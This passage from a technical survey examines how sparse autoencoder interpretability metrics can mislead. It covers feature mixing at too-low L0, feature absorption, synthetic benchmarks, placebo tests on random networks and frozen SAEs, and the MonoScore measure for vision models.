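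Their smallest toy model has five features at right angles to one another in a 20-dimensional space. Each is present 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with each other. An SAE with an L0 of 2 found all five features exactly. They started training an SAE with an L0 of 1.8 from the correct solution, so a bad result couldn't be due to training getting stuck somewhere else. Training still moved away from the correct solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on some of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, those latents took on a negative amount of the first feature. Most pairs of topics in language rarely occur together, so a latent for French poetry might end up containing a small negative amount of a "Harry Potter" feature.

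A two-feature example shows why mixing lowers the error. Suppose one feature is present when the text is a recipe and the other when it gives quantities in grams. Their directions, $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{g}$, have length 1 and are at right angles, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The SAE has two latents, but only one can be active at a time. If the active latent has direction $\mathbf{d}$, also of length 1, the lowest possible squared error on an activation $\mathbf{x}$ is $\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2 - (\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x})^2$. The latents have directions $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{g}$ in the correct SAE, and $\mathbf{r}$ and $(\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{g})/\sqrt2$ in the mixed SAE.

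| Text | Share of texts | Error of correct SAE | Error of mixed SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe without grams | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Grams without a recipe | 20% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Recipe with grams | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Both SAEs have an L0 of 0.8, while the true L0 is 1.2. The correct SAE has to leave out one feature whenever both are present. The mixed SAE reconstructs those texts perfectly and makes errors only on texts with grams but no recipe, where its output includes half of the absent recipe feature. If both latents could be active at once, the correct SAE would have no error and mixing would have no advantage.

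Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a version for any number of features. When an SAE has to leave out some of the features that are present, the correct solution is not even a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent moves away from it. The proof covers SAEs without bias terms, and for these it implies positive mixing between any two features that ever occur together when some must be left out. In the experiments, however, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. This is probably because the trained SAEs had a bias, which can supply the average amount of a missing feature on every input. A latent then only has to correct for how much the amount differs from the average when the latent is active, which depends on the correlation.

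They also built a larger toy model, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 11, the SAE again found every feature. At 18 it found many of them, but at 5 every latent was a mixture of features. The trained SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. The trained SAE had the lower error at every L0 they plotted below 11, so a researcher who relied on the usual plot of error against L0 would reject the correct SAE.

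This comparison also shows the type of failure, which experiments on real networks often can't do. The correct SAE scored worse although nobody had optimised it, so reconstruction error was never a valid way to rank SAEs below the true L0. The remedy is to raise L0, preferably from the start. An SAE whose L0 rose gradually from 2 to 11 during training still had many wrong features at the end, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 found the right ones.

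Nobody knows the true L0 of a real model, if it has one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average similarity between pairs of SAE directions, which rises when many latents contain some of the same feature. In the toy models, this similarity is lowest at the true L0. For SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rises sharply below an L0 of about 200, and the SAEs also do best near that value on a benchmark of more than 100 concept-detection tasks. Most of the SAEs in a public catalogue that they checked have an L0 below 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the estimate mainly for ruling out values that are too low, because the curve can be almost flat over a wide range. The estimate would probably work less well for an SAE trained with an orthogonality penalty, such as OrtSAE, because the penalty directly lowers the similarity whether or not L0 is right.

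### Feature absorption

In the example above, the mixed SAE's recipe latent does not activate on recipes that list grams. This is feature absorption, one of the two faults that OrtSAE targets. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, traced it to cases where one feature implies another, as "this word is 'short'" implies "this word starts with S". A readable SAE would activate two latents for "short". But if the latent for "short" also contains the "starts with S" direction, the "starts with S" latent can stay off, so the SAE uses one fewer active latent with no loss of accuracy.

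They prove this for a general feature $\mathbf{f}_1$ and a specific feature $\mathbf{f}_2$ at right angles. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The specific latent has the direction $\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\mathbf{f}_1$, and when both features are present, the general latent's activation falls from 1 to $1-\delta$. The output is then

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{f}_1 + (\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\,\mathbf{f}_1) = \mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2,$$

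which is exactly right for any $\delta$. The total activation, which the L1 penalty counts, averages $p_{10} + (2-\delta)\,p_{11}$, where $p_{10}$ is how often the general feature occurs alone and $p_{11}$ how often both occur. If these are 20% and 5%, full absorption lowers the total from 0.30 to 0.25. (The specific latent's direction gets longer in this proof. If all directions must have length 1, the total still falls, to about 0.27.) Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on four features with these frequencies, and it learned the absorbed solution. When the features were independent, it recovered all four.

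The effect can occur even if the specific feature does not always imply the general one. In a test where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still fired when both were present, but at about two-thirds of its usual strength.

"A is for Absorption" uses spelling to look for absorption in real models, because anyone can check a word's first letter. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S did not fire on "short", but a latent specific to that word did. Switching off the "short" latent made the model much less able to name the first letter. After the "starts with S" direction was removed from the "short" latent, switching that latent off no longer had a significant effect, so it had also been supplying the first letter.

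Chanin and colleagues measured absorption on words whose first letter a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled examples) identifies correctly. Their absorption rate is the share of these words on which none of the SAE's main latents for that letter fires and one other latent clearly supplies the letter. They consider this rate conservative because it misses cases where the main latents fire weakly or several latents absorb the letter together. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma and some of their own for Llama and Qwen models. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and in SAEs with a lower L0, so changes that make an SAE look more detailed and more concise also make its general latents miss more cases.

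Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that, on Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE. The small dictionaries inside a Matryoshka SAE have too few latents to give each word its own, so they have no specific latents to cover the cases a general latent misses. The Matryoshka SAE had a slightly higher reconstruction error, so the usual metric would have favoured the BatchTopK SAE.

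A person who inspects the examples on which a "starts with S" latent fires is unlikely to notice absorption, because all of those examples do start with S. The raters in the SoLU study had the same limitation. Auto-interpretability tests also include text on which the latent doesn't fire, but this text is often chosen at random and so seldom contains the few words that the latent misses. This matters most for a latent meant to detect something like deception, because missing a few cases could make it useless as a monitor.

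### A synthetic model with 16,384 features

Toy models with 5 or 50 features are much simpler than language. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a larger one as a shared benchmark. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so the features have to overlap. Of these features, 10,880 are arranged in 128 trees. A feature in a tree can occur only if its parent does, and never together with a sibling, just as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. A few features are common and most are rare, and on average 34 are present at once. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for real models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

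Two scores compare an SAE's latents with the true features. The direction score is the average cosine similarity between latents and the features they are paired with. The firing score is F1, a standard measure that equals 1 if each latent fires exactly when its feature is present.

Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit whatever the earlier ones left over, explained the most variance but did poorly on both feature-recovery scores. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both, despite poor reconstruction. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that features overlapped more, the Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. They conclude that these SAEs exploit accidental overlaps between directions, which improves the fit without identifying any feature.

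No SAE had a firing score above about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to extract. Some of that gap may arise because there were four times as many features as latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as part of the problem SAEs need to solve, since they expect real SAEs to have fewer latents than features too.

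### An audit of the alternative scores

If reconstruction error can't rank SAEs, researchers need other scores. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) applied eight types of measure to more than 200 SAEs. They found that a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on the other measures. For example, the Matryoshka SAE reconstructed slightly worse than competing SAEs but was best on five of the eight.

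These other measures are proxies too. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested whether they agree with the ground truth, using 35 SAEs (five designs at seven values of L0) trained on the synthetic model with 16,384 features. Three of the measures can work without real text. Two of these, sparse probing and spurious correlation removal, also appeared in the OrtSAE comparison. Sparse probing detects a concept from a few latents. Spurious correlation removal deletes the latents for an irrelevant property, such as gender, to make a classifier less biased. The third, targeted probe perturbation, trains a classifier for each of several related classes, deletes the latents that matter most to one of them, and measures how much more this damages that classifier than the others.

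Chanin built versions of these tests from the synthetic features and calculated the correlation between each measure's ranking of the 35 SAEs and the true ranking. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and −1 means they are in reverse order.

| Measure | Latents used or deleted | Correlation with direction score | Correlation with firing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
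| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |

(The sparse probing rows are for concepts that combine a feature the SAE has room for with one it doesn't.)

With 500 deletions, spurious correlation removal tended to give better SAEs lower scores. A plausible reason is that a good SAE stores gender in one or two latents, so most of the deletions destroy other information, whereas a bad SAE spreads gender over many latents, so the deletions remove more of it. Even with only 10 deletions, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin constructed from the true features.

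The 0.60 correlation for targeted probe perturbation isn't reassuring either. As a control, Chanin ran the same test on features too rare for the SAEs to have learned, where a good measure should show no relationship with quality, and found a correlation of 0.71. Sparse probing did much better on its controls, but its scores saturate. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

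Chanin also followed SAEs for Gemma 2 2B through training. With 500 deletions, both of the other measures fell during training. With 50 or more deletions, targeted probe perturbation fell in every SAE tested. Chanin treats these declines as a clear fault in the measures, arguing that a trained SAE must be better than an untrained one. But in the toy models with a low L0, training started from the correct features and made them worse, so the declines alone could mean that the SAEs got worse. A fault in the measures is more likely, because they disagreed with the known truth in the synthetic tests.

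The most reliable measure in the audit was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. When Chanin repeated it five times on the same SAE, its score varied by about 0.2%, compared with 23% for targeted probe perturbation with 50 deletions. Chanin ran this version only on real models, so the evidence that it tracks the ground truth is indirect and comes from ordinary sparse probing on the synthetic model. It could distinguish very different SAE designs but had difficulty with variants of the same design. On four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each trained three times, the measure with 16 latents ranked a different variant first each time.

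The audit weakens some of the evidence for orthogonality penalties. OrtSAE's gains on spurious correlation removal were only 0.014 on Gemma and 0.048 on Llama. Chanin estimates that two single-run scores must differ by at least 0.031 with 10 deletions, or 0.086 with 500, for noise to be an unlikely explanation. OrtSAE's lower absorption rate is stronger evidence, although the audit did not examine that measure. The audit weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs less. Their lead on five SAEBench measures included the two discredited ones, but Matryoshka SAEs also recovered the known features best.

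### Monosemantic neurons at no cost

A 2022 study by Jermyn and colleagues, also with known features, had a better outcome. It examined the neurons of small networks rather than SAEs. The researchers created 512 features, each present in about one input in 64, so an input contained about eight features on average. They compressed these features into 64 numbers with a fixed random matrix, then trained a network with one layer of 1,024 neurons to recover them.

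Because they knew the features, they could present them one at a time and record how each neuron responded. They measured a neuron's monosemanticity by dividing its strongest response by the sum of its positive responses to all the features. A neuron that responds at strength 1 to one feature and 0.25 to each of two others scores 1/1.5, or about 0.67. They called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999. They also plotted every neuron's response to every feature and confirmed that high-scoring neurons responded to a single feature.

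Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but differed greatly in how monosemantic they were. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, 5 had two, and the other 4 had a neuron that scored above 0.9. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features.

The monosemantic neurons all had moderately negative biases, which keep a neuron silent unless its input is strong enough. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with biases of about −1. This silenced every neuron at first, so they pulled the biases weakly towards zero until the neurons began to fire, and removed this pull for the second half of training. Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, and the loss was slightly lower. On a harder task involving absolute values, the method also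 needed a high learning rate or a weaker pull, but the more monosemantic networks had a clearly lower loss.

They used the monosemanticity score to find what monosemantic neurons have in common, then changed that property instead of training on the score. This doesn't fully explain the success, because they report that directly penalising activation, as an L1 term does, worked about as well. The conditions were also favourable, because the features were independent and there were twice as many neurons as features. The network therefore gained little by mixing features, unlike an SAE with correlated features and too low an L0. Even so, about 64 highly polysemantic neurons remained, which mostly adjusted the network's confidence in its output.

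### Features that real models may not have

All these experiments use features that are fixed directions and add together, but real models may represent features differently. Researchers have found concepts that a model represents as a circle rather than a direction, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mention two broader alternatives. In one, a feature is a curved surface along which the activation can move. In the other, the way attention works confines activations to shapes with flat sides and corners. If either is right, there may be no list of directions for an SAE to find, and perhaps no true L0.

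Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that this makes the failures more worrying. SAEs are designed for features that are directions, so a type of SAE that can't find such features in data made to suit it is unlikely to do better on a real model. This is a convincing reason not to trust low reconstruction error by itself, but it is a much weaker guide to how badly real SAEs fail. That depends on how many features a model has, how strongly they correlate and how deep their hierarchies go, and nobody can measure these. However, the benchmark reproduces several patterns seen in SAEs for language models, including the good features and poor reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs, which suggests its settings are not wildly unrealistic.

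Whether a measure appears to work can still depend on the design of the synthetic model. When Chanin varied that design, the correlation between spurious correlation removal and the direction score ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. A researcher who had tried only the most favourable design would have recommended spurious correlation removal as a measure.

Synthetic features also have no meaning. Each is an arbitrary direction, so these experiments can show that a latent matches a feature but not that a person could understand it. For the same reason, Chanin could not test auto-interpretability scores this way, although they are the most direct attempt to automate human judgement. A language model could also use features that are clean directions but correspond to nothing a person would recognise. An SAE that recovered all of them would pass every test of this kind, even though nobody could describe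 its latents.

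## Tests on random networks and random components

Researchers can't use synthetic features to test auto-interpretability scores, but they have tested these and several other scores on networks or SAEs in which some or all parameters are random.

If an untrained network gets as high an interpretability score as a trained one, the score is not evidence that anyone has found something the trained network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that SAEs, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random neural networks. Its title refers to a neuroscience study that put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time reported brain regions that predicted social emotions. The 2025 paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit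 alternative hypotheses.

A failed placebo test shows that a high score is not enough to establish that a network has learned structure. The trained network may still contain real learned features that the score doesn't distinguish from simpler ones. The test also doesn't show that optimising the score does harm, which would require an experiment that optimises it. It does indicate a risk, because if random networks can score well, there are ways to get a high score without learned structure, and training on the score might find them.

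### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with several altered versions:

- The "step 0" version has the weights that the model had before training.
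- The re-randomised versions replace each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One version also randomises the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input, and another keeps the trained ones.
- The control keeps the trained weights but gives each token a new random embedding every time it occurs, so the word "cat" never looks the same twice.

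They scored 100 latents from each SAE with an auto-interpretability test in which the judge decides whether the latent fires on highlighted tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction was also much more similar between the trained and random versions than between either and the control. The gap in auto-interpretability scores between trained and random versions was wider for small models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

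A random transformer still receives information about which token it is reading. A token's random embedding is the same each time the token occurs, and the residual stream carries it through the layers, so an SAE can learn a latent that fires on "cat". The description "the word cat" is then correct and predicts the latent's firing very well. The score is right in the sense that the latent is easy to describe, but the description covers only the text and not what the model has learned to do with it.

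Heap and colleagues also explored why SAEs can reconstruct random networks so well. Suppose the activations are $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{s}$, where $\mathbf{s}$ holds rare features and the columns of $\mathbf{D}$ are their directions. A random layer $\mathbf{W}$ turns this into

$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\,\mathbf{s},$$

which has the same rare features in new directions. A random layer can therefore pass on sparse structure that was already in the input. In their toy experiments, random MLPs even seemed to add some. SAEs could reconstruct the MLPs' outputs with nearly as few active latents when the inputs were plain Gaussian noise as when the inputs had sparse features. They leave open which of the two effects matters more in transformers.

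In an earlier study of chess models, SAEs revealed much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Language may be a harder case for the placebo test because single words are already rare and meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a fork, need not be rare.

One measure, the token entropy of the latents, did separate trained from random language models. In trained models it rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features. In random models it was generally lower and did not show this rise. But Takahashi and colleagues, in their work on TopK language models, treated lower values of a similar entropy as better and as a sign of specialisation. By that standard, the latents of a random transformer would look more specialised than those of a trained one. Penalising token entropy could therefore push a network towards detectors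 for single words, which are easy to describe but reveal little about how the network works.

### The comparison in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with some of the measures in SAEBench. They trained one set of SAEs on layer 10 of the trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and another on the same layer of its step 0 version. The SAEs for the trained model did much better on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal, but only slightly better on auto-interpretability.

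The probing result partly reflects a difference between the language models. A classifier applied directly to the residual stream, without an SAE, reaches 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so the concepts are harder to detect in the random model's activations to begin with. The 84% is not very surprising, since tasks such as identifying a language or a news topic depend heavily on which words occur. Comparing SAE latents with single coordinates of the residual stream gives better evidence about the SAEs themselves. On the random model, the latents did about as well as the coordinates, or worse.

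Targeted probe perturbation, which measures how selectively one can damage a classifier by deleting latents, favoured the random model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because the measure depends on changes in accuracy and the random model's classifiers start at much lower accuracy. Their caution is reasonable, but Chanin later audited the measure on synthetic features and also found it unreliable when every SAE had the same underlying model.

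The two studies used different auto-interpretability tests. Karvonen and colleagues asked the judge which whole passages activate a latent, and they suggest that this may explain part of the difference in results. A comment in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* similarly summarises several interpretability researchers' replies as saying that Heap and colleagues' results are valid but partly due to the scoring pipeline. The gap was also small with the other test, so the pipeline is probably not the whole explanation.

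### Feature recovery with 3,200 synthetic features

Randomising the language model tests whether a score depends on what the model learned. Keeping the trained model and randomising part of the SAE tests whether the score depends on what the SAE learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran this second test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after testing SAEs on synthetic data. Several of them had also designed OrtSAE.

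The synthetic data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 present on average. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so a mismatch in either setting could not explain any failure. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs (JumpReLU learns a firing threshold for each latent) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9%. When a few features were common and most were rare, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

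TopK's lead is surprisingly large, because BatchTopK should, if anything, suit the data better. The number of features present varies between inputs, mostly from about 11 to 29. TopK keeps exactly 20 latents on every input, while BatchTopK keeps 20 on average across a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think that TopK's strict limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. Alternatively, the other designs may have needed different training settings. Korznikov and colleagues also ran all four designs on SynthSAEBench, the synthetic model with 16,384 features. Matryoshka SAEs recovered features worst there, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found them best on the same benchmark.

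These extra runs also complicate the case against reconstruction, because in them the SAEs that reconstructed better also tended to recover more features. TopK came first and Matryoshka last on both explained variance and feature recovery, and the order in between was nearly the same. This differs from the toy models where L0 was too low. Still, explaining 71% of the variance is not enough to show that an SAE has found the true features.

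### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

For the tests on real activations, they mainly used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes how strongly each latent fires, and the decoder holds the latents' directions. Korznikov and colleagues made three kinds of partly random SAE:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
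- With a frozen encoder, the patterns that latents respond to stay random, and training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the directions.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but it must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

Their headline result is that the frozen SAEs score 0.87 on auto-interpretability, where fully trained ones score 0.90. The figures are 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, for which they use RAVEL, the attribute-changing test. However, the frozen scores come from different SAEs. The 0.69 is for a frozen decoder and the 0.73 for a soft-frozen one. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 show larger gaps:

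| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single frozen SAE matches the trained one on everything. Across this layer, a later Gemma layer and a layer of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference in the remaining cases is weak evidence that the SAEs are equally good. Still, the gaps are much smaller than one would hope if these scores measured whether an SAE had found a model's real features.

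On the other two layers, the causal-editing scores are close together for a different reason. One frozen SAE on Llama explained none of the variance, and its probing accuracy was exactly 0.5, which is chance level. But it still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. RAVEL averages success at changing the target attribute with success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. The trained SAE scored only slightly higher than that, so even a placebo that does nothing would score almost as well.

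OrtSAE's orthogonality penalty barely changed three measures, and these are the same three that respond only weakly when part of an SAE is random. Their lack of change is therefore poor evidence that the penalty does not improve the latents.

### Whether the frozen decoders are fair placebos

Auto-interpretability and probing use only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder. The encoder still learns with both kinds of frozen decoder, so the frozen encoder is the fairer control for these two scores, and it did clearly worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on auto-interpretability, where guessing gives 0.5.

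The soft-frozen decoder has a second problem. A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds restrictive, but it lets a direction of length 1 become

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{d}_0 + 0.6\,\mathbf{u},$$

where $\mathbf{d}_0$ is the random starting direction and $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction at right angles to it. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles to any given feature, and even the closest of 73,728 would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with it. After the permitted movement, that latent could reach about 0.67. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any latent is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out an exact match, but a partial match may be enough for a good score.

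They also varied the limit. The table adds their results for directions that cannot move at all, from the same kind of random starting point:

| Minimum similarity to start | Largest new component | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
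| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The causal editing score falls by about 0.05 as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95, and by another 0.12 when no movement is allowed. Explained variance follows the same pattern. Much of the editing performance therefore seems to depend on a small learned component. This makes the soft-frozen result stronger evidence that directions can be quite inaccurate without lowering the score than that random directions work as well as learned ones. Probing shows no such pattern, which suggests that it hardly depends on the directions.

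Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft limit because of how ordinary SAEs train. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance, though most of its directions were still close to their random starting values. By the end of training it explained 86%. They present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs, and recommend that anyone who proposes a new design also train the three frozen versions and report the gap on each measure. Reporting the three versions separately would avoid the problem with their own headline figures.

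### Causal tests with a flexible map

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a popular causal test can also give a perfect score to a random network, even though the test changes the network's activations and measures the effect on its output.

The test starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses. For example, a network should continue the sentence "Anna and Ben were in the shop, and Ben gave a drink to" with "Anna". It might do this by storing one variable, whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and then outputting the other person. To test this, a researcher runs the network on the sentence but replaces the activations that supposedly store the variable with those from another sentence, in which the first person named is the giver. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output "Ben". This swap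 is called an interchange intervention, and the score is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

The variable may not sit in particular neurons, so researchers first train an alignment map. This is an invertible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. They swap those coordinates, convert the result back into ordinary activations and let the network continue. Training adjusts the map so that the swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts. The training therefore optimises essentially what the score measures, although the network itself stays fixed.

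With a linear map, training can only choose which directions to swap. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves the task fits every network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The two main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, in each layer, every possible answer can be produced by some activation. Roughly speaking, the map itself can then identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and choose activations that make the network give that answer.

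The proof doesn't guarantee that training can find such a map, and it assumes that the network can do the task. In practice, Sutter and colleagues found such maps even for networks that couldn't do the task. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one above. Only the two largest models learned the task, but a nonlinear map reached perfect accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage of the model's training, including before it began.

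The test was more informative when it used a linear map, or when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data. The linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability during training but sometimes exceeded it, so even a linear map may partly learn the task itself. The nonlinear map did badly on the new names, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names rather than how the network processes sentences in general.

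Restricting the map to linear functions works well only if the network stores the variable linearly. If it doesn't, the researcher must choose between a linear map that may miss the variable and a nonlinear one that may find it in any network. Testing on new inputs doesn't require assuming linear storage, and it is how Gao and colleagues checked their nested-list circuit.

### One description for many latents

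A description can also fail a kind of placebo test if it would fit a different latent just as well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand for an earlier project. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared a label with at least one other latent. They labelled 101 of the latents "plural nouns".

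McCann calls this descriptive collision, and counts two labels as colliding only if they are exactly the same string. All the shared labels could be correct, so the 82.1% is not an error rate. The figure also pools two models and many layers. If a latent in Gemma and one in Pythia both respond to plural nouns, they should share a label. Of the 106 labels that occur more than once, 60 appear in more than one layer. The sample is also narrow. The most common labels mostly concern singular and plural nouns or verbs, and latents chosen at random from an SAE would probably share labels less often. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide even more than human ones but has not measured this.

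The labels are still informative. Identifying one latent out of 722 takes 9.5 bits, and a label provides 6.65 of them on average. The remaining 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven latents. Some of the annotators' notes include details that the labels leave out. For example, one of the latents labelled "plural nouns" responds mainly in algebra and another in scientific text.

The usual auto-interpretability test hardly penalises this loss of detail, because it uses random text for comparison, and "plural nouns" may be enough to tell the algebra latent's passages from random ones. Selecting descriptions by this score might therefore favour general ones that fit a whole group of latents. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) point out a different weakness of average scores: the latents with the largest share of an SAE's activation tend to be less interpretable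 and more redundant than the rest.

McCann proposes two corrections. The first, which takes less compute, divides a latent's score by the number of latents with the same label. This would cut the score of each "plural nouns" latent by a factor of 101, even where the label is exactly right. The second replaces random text with passages that activate a similar latent but not the one being scored. The label "plural nouns" would then do no better than chance at separating the algebra latent from the scientific one, while "plural nouns in algebra" could succeed. McCann has not yet run this test, which would take about 32 times as much compute per latent as the usual one.

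## Cases where optimising the metric also improved a second measure

Optimising an interpretability score sometimes improves a second measure too. In the clearest example, researchers trained SAEs for image models on a score called MonoScore, and another measure also improved in every setting they tried.

### MonoScore

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced MonoScore on the idea that a latent with one meaning should fire on similar images. An image encoder, a network that turns each image into a vector, supplies the similarity. Let $s_{nm}$ be the cosine similarity between the vectors for images $n$ and $m$, and let $a_n$ be the latent's activation on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the dataset. In the form that later work trains on, the score is

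$$\text{MonoScore} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}.$$

This is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the latent. Suppose a latent fires on only three images, two of polar bears and one of a hockey match, with activations of 1, 0.8 and 0.5. The two bear images have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.2 to the hockey image.

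| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear 1 and bear 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Bear 1 and hockey | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Bear 2 and hockey | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1.7 | | 0.90 |

The score is 0.90/1.7, or about 0.53. If the latent stopped firing on the hockey match, only the first pair would count and the score would be 0.9.

MonoScore agreed fairly well with human judgement before anyone used it as a training objective. Pach and colleagues showed people two sets of images, each of which strongly activated a different unit, and asked which set was more focused on a single concept. Over 1,000 questions, people chose the set from the higher-scoring unit 79% of the time. Agreement rose from 55.7% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The studies of decorrelation described above had no comparable check.

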